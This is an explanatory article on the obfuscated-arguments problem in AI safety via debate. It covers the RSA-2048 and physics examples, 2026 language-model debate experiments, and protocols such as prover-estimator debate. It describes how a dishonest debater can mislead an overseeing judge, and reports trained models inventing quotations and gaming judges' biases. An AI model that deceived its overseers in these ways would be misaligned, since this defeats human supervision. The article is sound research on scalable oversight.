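A judge could avoid these difficulties by refusing any argument too long to check in full. Nobody could then win a debate about RSA-2048 by splitting ranges, but the judge would also have to refuse an honest debater whose only argument for a correct answer is that long.

Researchers call the two aims soundness, meaning that an honest opponent can beat a dishonest debater, and completeness, meaning that an honest debater with a correct answer can win. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. A judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated is safe from obfuscated arguments. The drawback depends on how many honest arguments the judge also ignores.

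In 2020, Barnes and Christiano expected this drawback to be serious, because the judge could trust only arguments small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Prover-estimator debate similarly requires arguments that small errors can't overturn, because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it, the protocol "cannot distinguish between true and false arguments made via unstable decompositions".

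### Both sides can make the same objection

Barnes and Christiano set the two arguments about RSA-2048 side by side:

| | Honest debater | Dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | RSA-2048 has prime factors | RSA-2048 has no prime factors |
| First claim | Lemma L is true | There is no prime factor less than X |
| Second claim | If L is true, the primality test is always right when it reports a composite number | There is no prime factor greater than X |

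The honest debater also reports that the test found RSA-2048 to be composite. If the debater uses Fermat's test, L is Fermat's theorem.

The honest debater objects to the split because one of the two claims must be false, though it can't tell which. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the proof. Only one objection is true, but a judge who can't factor the number and doesn't yet trust the proof has no direct way to know which.

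Any general rule about such objections applies to both the liar's argument and the honest one. Both stand if an argument holds until somebody shows where it goes wrong, and both fail if an opponent can defeat an argument by claiming that it has a flaw somewhere.

The judge can't tell the arguments apart by looking at their details either. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Suppose each argument has a million leaves, and exactly one leaf of the dishonest argument is false. A judge who checks a thousand leaves at random has only a one in a thousand chance of finding it. If the judge starts with even odds that an argument is honest and finds nothing wrong in a thousand leaves, the odds should rise to only about 1.001 to 1.

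The judge has to check most of the leaves to tell the arguments apart reliably. Barnes and Christiano point out that a judge who can check that many doesn't need a complicated debate. Both sides can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them for mistakes.

A reader of their post suggested a similar scheme in which each debater writes a detailed argument at the start and the other may quote short passages from it. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. But it only works for arguments short enough to write down in full.

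The difficulty can also arise without an opponent. In iterated amplification, a related training proposal, a system answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, which copies of the system answer. Barnes explained that the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the system can't answer. The resulting tree of questions leads to a wrong answer, and one can't always tell it from a good tree without working through all of it.

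### Mistakes in a short proof are easy to find

Barnes and Christiano used the RSA-2048 example as a simple illustration and did not believe it would defeat debate. They acknowledged that the two arguments look very different. One is a short proof about a test, and the other is a claim that none of an enormous number of candidates is a factor.

The honest debater might be able to use this difference. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the honest debater's proof contains a mistake, and believes that a capable opponent would find a mistake 99% of the time if there was one. The dishonest debater has a strong reason to look, because finding a mistake would win it the debate. If it can't name one, the chance that the proof contains a mistake falls to about 1%.

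The same reasoning doesn't help the dishonest debater. Its opponent would have practically no chance of finding a factor of RSA-2048 even if one existed, so its failure to name one is almost no evidence about whether the number is prime. The chance that the argument is flawed stays at 50%. The judge only needs to know that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number.

Another reader asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. In this example the judge could, because the proof of Fermat's theorem fits on a page and a computer can quickly rerun the test.

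An obfuscated argument therefore has to meet a further condition. The honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw in the honest argument if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano give three possible reasons for this:

- It isn't true, because a flaw in the honest argument would also be hard to find.
- It is true, but the honest debater doesn't know that.
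- The honest debater knows it from having seen many similar cases, and can't turn this experience into an argument that the judge can follow.

Barnes and Christiano thought judges could learn to recognise and forbid arguments like the one about factors. But they suspected that other dishonest arguments would be harder to tell from honest ones, and noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. For example, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later.

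### The physics debates

Their evidence for harder cases comes from debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of lay judges. The first judges, whom the team recruited through the online service Positly, often made poor decisions, at least partly because they weren't paying attention or reasoning carefully. The team then added a short screening test. To pass, a person had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The new judges were therefore careful readers who would probably find the debate problems hard.

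The team also had to keep the debates about physics rather than the wording of the problems, so debaters could ask a separate person what a problem meant. This person knew about as much physics as a judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, for example, the dishonest debater supports the answer "It speeds up" by answering yes to two questions.

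Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees without checking every node. At every early split, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. One reader noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

As far as Barnes and her colleagues could tell, one could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. They didn't say how many questions that was, or how often a dishonest debater won this way. The reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if those experts could find the flaws. Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically, and that she would be excited to see people try. She added that this is difficult to test with people, because they may not be very good at a strategy that AI systems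 could master.

So a better physicist might have found the flaws quickly. For factoring, a reduction to a hard problem rules this out, but there is no such reduction here. If the debaters just needed another hour with each problem, giving the honest side more time would have been enough.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano also drew two honest argument trees. Each already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. In the tree about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf, and they thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular node. The debater hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support that node. The honest side would have had to restructure that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg.

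The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

This high bar comes from the scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. The honest debater gains about 0.04 nats if the judge finds the leaf true and loses about 3.7 nats if the judge finds it false. The honest debater therefore comes out ahead on average only if the judge thinks the leaf is at least 98.9% likely to be true. A layperson who has read two short statements about buoyancy will rarely be that sure.

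Small doubts also add up. If an argument needs 30 independent leaves to be true, and each has a 96% chance, the chance that all are true is only 29%. The dishonest debater can therefore call every leaf of a correct argument very likely and still say that the conclusion is probably wrong. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each leaf should be only 74% sure that all 30 are true.

### Why honest arguments can be long and unnatural

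The physics trees suggest two signs of an obfuscated argument. It is long and depends on many steps all being right, and it doesn't reflect the reasons that would actually lead anyone to believe the answer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that neither sign is reliable, because honest arguments for a lay judge often have both.

An expert can be confident for reasons that are hard to pass on. In the practice debate about the two pipes, Barnes's appeal to perpetual motion was short, but it relied on knowing why perpetual motion machines are impossible and how someone could make one from the pipes. A judge who didn't know this might need an explanation of the pressure and flow in each pipe, with many more steps. Barnes wouldn't have reached her belief that way, and the practice debate showed that she couldn't necessarily spot a mistake in such an explanation.

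Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write down, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson can check step by step. They give two reasons. Experts have concepts that pack a lot of reasoning into a few words, so an argument gets much longer without them. Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked in many past cases, rather than because they can derive it from simpler principles.

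A trained AI system could be in the same position. It might have learned to answer a question quickly in ways that don't help it find the mistake in a human-readable argument, because that argument has a completely different structure. Barnes and Christiano distinguish two possibilities. Every argument that people can follow may be so long and awkward that the system can't reliably find errors in it. Or some arguments may match the system's own concepts well enough for it to find any error, but it can't convince the judge that it is able to.

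In the second case, the honest debater would lose even though both debaters could check its argument. The RSA-2048 proof is an exception because the judge can understand why such proofs are easy to check.

The reader who asked about other experts proposed that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether its opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but she expected the honest debater to have trouble defending its reasons, such as having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach will get messy. She suggested that debate probably isn't a good way to supervise knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from reasoning step by step.

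### How common the problem is

Some researchers doubted from the start that obfuscated arguments would matter much in practice. Shah (2021), who summarised the post in his Alignment Newsletter under the title *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, wasn't sure whether to expect a problem. He thought that whatever techniques researchers use to make AI systems robust should also address it, but he was very confused about how those techniques would interact with the problem.

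Barnes set out two kinds of hope in 2025. One is that obfuscated arguments rarely come up. This could be because the recipe for building them doesn't work for most claims, or because there is usually a fairly short honest argument that a few errors can't overturn. Barnes thought exceptions to the second explanation were easy to find, such as Christiano's example of a system that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. But she said they might be relatively rare.

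She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Suppose the 30 leaves, each with a 96% chance of being true, formed three separate arguments of ten leaves, each enough to establish the conclusion. At least one argument would then hold with a probability of about 96%, compared with 29% when all 30 leaves have to be true. The dishonest debater could no longer cast doubt on the conclusion by slightly doubting every leaf. If honest debaters can usually find arguments like this, the physics trees make the problem look worse than it is.

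The other hope is to design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. In the primality proof, they could find a false branch if there was one, because their mathematical concepts let them quickly decide whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they couldn't do this in the argument about factors. A judge who could tell these situations apart could accept some long, fragile honest arguments without also accepting obfuscated ones. Barnes noted that this still wouldn't recover everything a system knows, because the system may know things for which no human-readable argument exists.

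Irving thought that weak forms of the problem were common but that giving the opponent more resources would usually settle them. He saw factoring as an exception because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is extremely wide. He hoped to show that such gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that a debate protocol can exploit. Nobody has shown this, and his hash function problem, in which the output must be all zeros, has a similar gap but no easy way to make test questions.

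Irving's and Barnes's positions are closer than they may seem, because extra computing power can resolve Irving's common cases, and Barnes was worried about cases it can't resolve. Neither estimated how many real questions belong to each group.

They also agreed about why there was so little evidence. Irving wrote that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, which discouraged researchers from studying it in detail. Barnes wanted well-trained, informed judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a demanding standard, such as whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers who only want to show that debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be shallow and use few resources, and a flaw in a shallow example is usually easy to find.

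### What the 2026 experiments measured

To detect an obfuscated argument, an experiment must show that both debaters know the answer is false and that neither can say where the argument for it goes wrong. Higher accuracy and better verdicts don't show this. Several groups ran debates between language models in 2026, but none of the designs below includes such a test.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both sides of a debate on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The model wrote a solution as Alice, then argued as Bob, in at most 150 words, that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Training with Bob raised the peak accuracy of Alice's answers from about 72.6% to 74.7%, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for longer. Bob criticised the whole solution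 directly, so nobody had to choose between branches of an argument.

In an additional experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, using the correct answers to calculate its reward. When Bob only had to classify each solution as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. A critic that knew an answer was wrong but couldn't locate the mistake would also struggle to convince a judge. Comparing the two rewards can't distinguish this explanation from the others. That would require checking whether Bob could name the first wrong step.

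Finding a mistake was also less useful than in the debates that Irving and colleagues imagined in 2018. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a wrong step can still end with the right number. Kenton and colleagues note that after finding a wrong step, the judge might still have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than checking one step.

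In another experiment, researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first it deliberately made unexplained leaps or gave answers that its own working didn't support, and many of these mistakes were blatant. With further training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, apparently because that was an easier way to win. A model that had learned to construct obfuscated arguments would be a much harder test.

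Bob learned to attack solutions without having found a real mistake. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob won on almost all problems because the judge favoured long critiques. So the judge must have rejected many correct solutions, as it would if it believed a dishonest debater's claim that an honest proof has a flaw somewhere. But Bob's invented quotations were specific, so anyone could see that they were false by comparing them with the solution.

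To save resources, the research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training instead of carrying it out. For each of 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but choosing stronger critiques made no significant difference.

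To save money, they had the critic write without reasoning first. It often listed several supposed mistakes, realised they weren't mistakes, and only then found a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust it. This critic started writing without knowing where the flaw was, but a little more thought was enough to find it, whereas more thought wouldn't help with an obfuscated argument. Arcadia Alignment plans to study protocols that encourage debaters to split problems into simpler subclaims, where the difference between these two cases would matter more.

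Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates without training the models on them. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer. For three of five pairs of debater and judge models, the judge did better with a critic than with the solver alone. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and could give the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. Those two cases aren't obfuscation either, because in an obfuscated argument the honest debater knows that the answer is wrong.

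According to Elasky and colleagues, the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol because the theory assumes a single argument and a single rebuttal. Their debaters indeed never split a claim and continue with one part, but Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates with many rounds of splitting, so the stated reason describes the problem too narrowly. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues does not test the problem, because wrong programs and wrong puzzle solutions often have a fault that someone can demonstrate directly.

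In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model with about a billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, motivated partly by obfuscated arguments. One copy, the prover, repeatedly split a claim about a long passage into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gave each subclaim a probability of being true. Training led either to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or to uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain this, and that the incentives in the theory don't reliably produce the intended behaviour in training.

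They used multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words and assumed that anyone with basic reading skills could answer them. A capable debater could find a false subclaim by rereading the text. The measures they tracked during training, such as the accuracy of the stated probabilities and the prover's reward, don't show whether the prover knew which of its subclaims were false. Poor results could therefore come from weak models or unstable training, even if no arguments were obfuscated.

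In October 2026, Li and colleagues still described obfuscated arguments as a "major obstacle" to earlier research on provably correct debate. They meant an obstacle in the theory, and the experiments haven't shown how often it appears in practice.

In the 2025 exchange with Barnes, Irving said that he and his colleagues hoped to build data sets for studying this, and another participant proposed one. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of theorem X, and the judge, who couldn't see it, would decide whether it used theorem Y. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so checking each step for errors wouldn't expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and the participant admitted it was unclear what independent evidence for this would look like.

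## Debate rules that make the liar pay for not knowing

In the debates about 8051 and RSA-2048, the honest debater has to choose the false branch, and the dishonest debater has an advantage when neither of them knows which branch is false. Since 2023, researchers have designed three protocols that try to remove this advantage. Range splitting fails under all three, but an honest argument with the same structure can fail too.

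Unlike 8051, the number 8053 is prime. An honest debater could argue that 8053 has no factor from 2 to 89 by splitting the range just as the liar does for 8051, and all its claims would be true. A rule that defeats the liar is much less useful if it also defeats this debater.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate to limit the work of both the judge and the honest debater. In its simplest version, the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with T steps. The debater defending the result states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. The opponent chooses the half with the mistake, and they repeat this until only one step is left for the judge to check.

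Suppose the dishonest debater claims that 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8051, as it would if 8051 were prime. The calculation takes twelve steps. At the halfway point, the dishonest debater correctly gives 162 as the remainder for 2¹²⁵, so the honest debater disputes the second half. The dishonest debater then gives 3468 for 2¹⁰⁰⁶ and 460 for 2⁴⁰²⁵, also correctly. The only claim left to check is that 460² has remainder 1, and the judge finds that the remainder is 2274. If the dishonest debater had given a wrong remainder earlier, the honest debater would have disputed the part of the calculation before it.

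The honest debater never has to guess, because it can run Fermat's test itself and compare the remainders. In general, for a calculation of T steps, its work grows like T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The honest strategy has the advantage even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

This doesn't help if the calculation is too long to run. Suppose the dishonest debater wanted to settle the RSA-2048 question by trying every divisor up to the square root. Halfway through, it would report that no divisor had worked. That is range splitting again, and the honest debater would need an astronomical number of divisions to check the report.

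The protocol is therefore useful only for arguments that the debaters can go through completely, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later described it as requiring them to write out the full argument. The liar can't do this for RSA-2048, because a machine writing a billion billion denials a second would need more than 10²⁸² years. The honest debater can write out its full argument, since Fermat's test takes only about two thousand squarings.

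An honest debater could also write out all 88 denials for 8053. It couldn't do this for a 617-digit prime, but it could use one of the much shorter known methods for proving that a number is prime. The rule only hurts an honest debater that has no short argument.

As Barnes noted in 2020, making debaters write out their arguments limits debate to the class MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, tossing coins if he likes. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur has a way of checking that meets two conditions:

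- If the answer is yes, some proof makes him accept with a probability of at least 2/3.
- If the answer is no, he accepts every proof with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can make his error as small as he likes by repeating the check and taking the majority verdict. If he had to decide without coins and without error, the class would be NP. MA needs only one Merlin. Doubly-efficient debate adds a second debater, which saves the judge work by pointing to the step to check, but doesn't let either side use an argument too long to write.

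Many useful arguments are too long in this sense. To defend a large change to a program, for example, a debater would have to document how and why each piece of the code works and answer every plausible criticism in advance. If each claim has ten subclaims and there are six levels, the full argument has a million leaves. The judge may need to look at only one leaf, but Li and colleagues point out that the debaters' work still grows with the whole tree. They consider this infeasible in most cases. In their slides on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed lying "without knowing where the flaw in the argument is" as a problem for future work.

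### Betting against the opponent's probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, returns to splitting an argument into subclaims but changes who chooses the branch. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims and never has to say which one is false. Alice has to say where his probabilities are wrong and in which direction.

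1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. If the subclaims were true and false in that combination, the main claim would be either true (1) or false (0).
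5. Alice receives this number minus Bob's earlier probability if she said "too low", the reverse if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round starts from Bob's probability for it.

At a leaf, the judge's verdict replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds count for more, so an honest Alice who catches Bob near the end can make up for earlier losses. She also gets a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

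Suppose Alice claims that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 89. Bob has run Fermat's test, so he gives this a probability of 0%. Alice splits her claim into two, one for 2–45 and one for 46–89. Bob says that exactly one of the two is false and that each is equally likely to be. Every combination he considers possible makes the main claim false, which agrees with his 0%. Alice therefore gains nothing in this round, whichever direction she chose.

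Alice picks 2–45, to which Bob has given a 50% chance of containing no factor. Suppose that he considers all 88 possible divisors equally likely, and that neither of them has time to try any. If Alice keeps narrowing the range towards 37, Bob's probabilities are as follows:

| Range Alice picks | Bob's probability of no factor | Bob's error if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 2–45 | 50% | 50% |
| 24–45 | 75% | 25% |
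| 35–45 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 35–40 | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| 35–37 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 37 | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Bob's probabilities stay consistent from one round to the next, so on average Alice gains nothing before the leaf. At the leaf, she can say that 98.9% is too low. As far as she knows, she'll gain 1/88 with probability 87/88 and lose 87/88 with probability 1/88, for an average of

87/88 × 1/88 − 1/88 × 87/88 = 0.

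If she says "too high", the gains and losses swap and the average is still zero. Under the earlier rules, she won the whole debate if she reached a true leaf, which she did 87 times out of 88. Under these rules, she gains about 1% as much from a true leaf as she loses from a false one.

The same thing happens with any number of subclaims. If Alice hides one flaw among q subclaims, Bob's error on the one she picks will probably be only 1/q, and only 1/q² if she does the same in the next round. With eight subclaims, his error falls from 12.5% to about 1.6%.

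With RSA-2048, the debaters can search the range when 40 rounds remain, and Alice may then know that it contains no factor. But by then Bob puts the probability that it contains one at only about 2⁻⁹⁸⁴, so she gains almost nothing by correcting him.

A liar who could find the flaw would score well. If Alice knew that 83 divides 8051 and Bob didn't, she could lead the debate to 83, say that his 98.9% was too high, and gain 87/88. The protocol relies on Bob being able to use whatever Alice knows. In the mathematics, he can run Alice's strategy as part of his own. In practice, the designers expect the debaters to be two copies of the same model, or two similar models. They acknowledged in a discussion of the paper that if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could make arguments that he couldn't defend against.

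### What the protocol guarantees

The rewards depend on ρ, which measures how sensitive a conclusion is to small errors in its subclaims, and on the number of levels, d. An honest Alice whose answer is correct can earn at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. This is the completeness guarantee. It assumes that she can answer every subclaim in her own argument and that each of her splits is at least as stable as ρ requires.

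Soundness limits what she can earn by lying. If her answers are correct on a fraction *a* of the questions, a suitable Bob can hold her average reward to at most

a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is as small as one likes, though a smaller η makes Bob's task more expensive. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest and always correct Alice earns at least 1/256. If she is wrong on half the questions, she earns at most 1/512 plus η. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can feasibly check her subclaims.

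To show that a suitable Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who gives every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth, her method shows how they are wrong, and Bob adjusts them to correct the error. After a limited number of adjustments, she can no longer tell the difference well enough to earn more than a small amount per round. Bob's final strategy is the list of these adjustments, each of which uses Alice's strategy.

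Nobody can carry out this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a reasonably small strategy for Bob exists, but training has to find it some other way. The strategy's size also grows like 2³𐞥, because Bob has to assign probabilities to all 2𐞥 combinations of answers. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims, a billion for ten and 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant.

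The guarantee also requires Alice to settle on a strategy before Bob finds a good reply to it. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this kind a Stackelberg equilibrium. When these conditions hold, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any single question.

### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

Suppose each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims is wrong by at most ε, and his errors may depend on each other in any way. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion he would draw from the subclaims is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require this for every ε.

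In range splitting, the conclusion depends on all q subclaims being true. If they really are all true, as they would be for 8053, Bob can still say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is then wrong by only 1/q about each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. The definition therefore requires

1 ≤ ρ × 1/q, so ρ must be at least q.

A conclusion can be wrong only if at least one subclaim is answered wrongly. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the probability that any of the q answers is wrong is at most q × ε. This bound holds for any rule for combining the subclaims, so no split into q subclaims can be less stable than one whose conclusion needs all of them.

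Such an argument can lose even when it is correct. Suppose the judge has set ρ to 4, and an honest Alice makes a one-level argument that needs 99 subclaims, all of them true. If Bob is honest too, she earns 1/4², or about 0.06. But if he gives her claim a 0% probability and says that exactly one subclaim is false but he doesn't know which, she can only say that he is slightly too pessimistic about one subclaim, which earns her 1/99, or about 0.01. Bob does better by lying, and Alice's correct argument earns less than the protocol is supposed to guarantee an honest prover.

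Setting ρ to 99 fixes the order of the rewards, because an honest Bob then loses only 1/99². But this also makes an honest prover's guaranteed advantage over a liar tiny. With a 617-digit prime and a range halved at each of about 1,024 levels, ρ is 2 and the advantage is about 2⁻¹⁰²⁵, which is too small for any training run to detect.

Arguments that weigh evidence are usually much more stable. Suppose the claim is that most published studies find a drug effective, and 66 of 99 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. To be sure of the wrong conclusion, Bob has to think each of the 66 has at least a 17/66 chance of being wrong, or about 26%, so ρ is about 3.9. In general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that ρ is 4 when two thirds of the studies are in favour. It doesn't grow with the number of studies, whereas ρ always equals q for an argument that needs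 every subclaim.

The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. It used conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors.

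Bob's lie about the 99 subclaims shows how much the two measures can differ. He gives each subclaim, taken on its own, a probability of 98/99, which is very close to the truth. But his statement also implies that if any 98 of them are true, the remaining one is certainly false, which is as wrong as it could be. The corrected definition counts this lie as a small error, so a stable argument has to withstand it.

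### Whether losing fragile arguments matters

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on many imprecise human judgements all being right. A two-thirds majority of such judgements, by contrast, would almost certainly still be a majority if the judge made a few mistakes.

Mathematical proofs and many computer programs also depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They don't know whether every important question can be divided this way.

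Some questions are unstable without being mathematical. One example from the discussion of the paper is whether the largest person in the world is a man. With billions of people, a small change in the average difference between men and women could change the answer from almost certainly yes to almost certainly no, so an estimate of that difference would have to be very precise.

According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the protocol gives no answer without stability, so instability doesn't produce false answers. But if it fails to answer a large share of the relevant questions, the protocol isn't very useful.

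Barnes made a stronger objection in 2025. She was impressed by the technical work, but she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post, or that it should much change anyone's opinion about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also called the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the title in their 2026 revision, but they claim there only to mitigate the problem.

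Bob no longer has to find a factor of RSA-2048 to stop the liar, which is progress. The objection is that the protocol also rejects long honest arguments that, like the liar's, need every step, such as those in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. Barnes and Christiano had asked how a judge could tell the two kinds of argument apart, and the protocol doesn't provide a way.

A fragile argument can still succeed if it is short. Suppose an honest proof has 32 steps, all necessary, and Alice splits it in half five times. With ρ = 2, she earns at least 1/64, which is a usable reward. For a proof of about a million steps, which takes 20 splits, that minimum falls to about one in two million. The honest proof about RSA-2048 is short enough that it can succeed, but this doesn't help an honest debater whose argument is both long and fragile.

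### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. Alice again splits her claim into q subclaims, and this time she says which are true and which are false. Bob checks how many mistakes it would take to change her conclusion. If too few would change it, he objects and she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

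Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing all the answers at once would change the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the overall total as small as possible. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

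Finding these weights is a linear programming problem, which means minimising a sum subject to linear inequalities. Bob then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose Alice's conclusion is false. If one corrected all of her false answers, the conclusion would change, so those answers form a sensitive block with a total weight of at least 1. Since all the weights add up to at most ρ, Bob picks one of her false answers with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in the next round. Over d rounds, he reaches a leaf where the judge can see that she is wrong with a probability of at least

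1/ρᵈ.

Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. He doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false, or even which are probably false. Alice gains nothing from not knowing this herself, because Bob's chance of catching her doesn't depend on what she knows.

If 66 of 99 papers support Alice's claim, according to her, Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and picks one of them at random. If the majority doesn't really support her, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, so he catches a false one about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support her, a single mistake would change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The table shows how ρ changes for various arguments from 99 subclaims, and how unlikely Bob is to catch a lie if Alice makes the same kind of argument at three levels:

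| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's guaranteed chance over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Most are true, and she says all 99 are | 2.0 | 1 in 8 |
| Most are true, and she says 66 are | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| Most are true, and she says 55 are | 9.2 | 1 in 770 |
| Most are true, and she says 50 are | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 have to be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

A chance of 1 in 59 is low, but the judge can repeat the debate. If Alice is lying, Bob will almost certainly catch her within a few hundred repetitions. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss shows that she is lying. The judge has to decide how many repetitions are feasible and set the limit for ρ accordingly.

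Under these rules, if a liar who uses range splitting divides the range into many intervals at once, ρ equals the number of intervals, and Bob objects. If she splits it in half each time, ρ is 2 and the argument passes his check, but she needs 1,024 rounds to reach single numbers. The protocol fixes the number of rounds in advance, and Li and colleagues assume that this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length. For a number with 2,048 binary digits, that might allow eleven rounds. Each leaf would then still be a claim about roughly 2¹⁰¹³ numbers, which no judge could check.

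She can't avoid this by combining the two. For her argument ρ equals q, so ρᵈ is the number of leaves, which is about 2¹⁰²⁴ however she arranges them. An honest debater that used range splitting on a 617-digit prime would face the same limits.

The new protocol has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need to find a reply to Alice's particular strategy. The guarantee also holds for each question, not just on average. But it still covers only stable arguments.

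### Why a better protocol would need to know more about the judge

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose that ρ is at least some fixed number at every split in an argument with d levels. To find out with a probability of at least 1 − e whether the conclusion is true, a protocol needs at least

(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

human judgements. For 90% reliability, this is 0.8 × ρᵈ. If an argument needs all of its million leaves to be true, that comes to 800,000 judgements.

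To prove this, Li and colleagues start with an argument whose conclusion is true and a checker that looks at m leaves. Some set of leaves can change the conclusion but has only a small chance, at most m/ρᵈ, of including any leaf the checker looks at. They change the correct answers only on that set, which makes the conclusion false. The checker usually sees exactly what it saw before, so it usually gives the same verdict. This works even if the checker can see the whole argument, has an honest Bob to help it, and can ask Alice any question.

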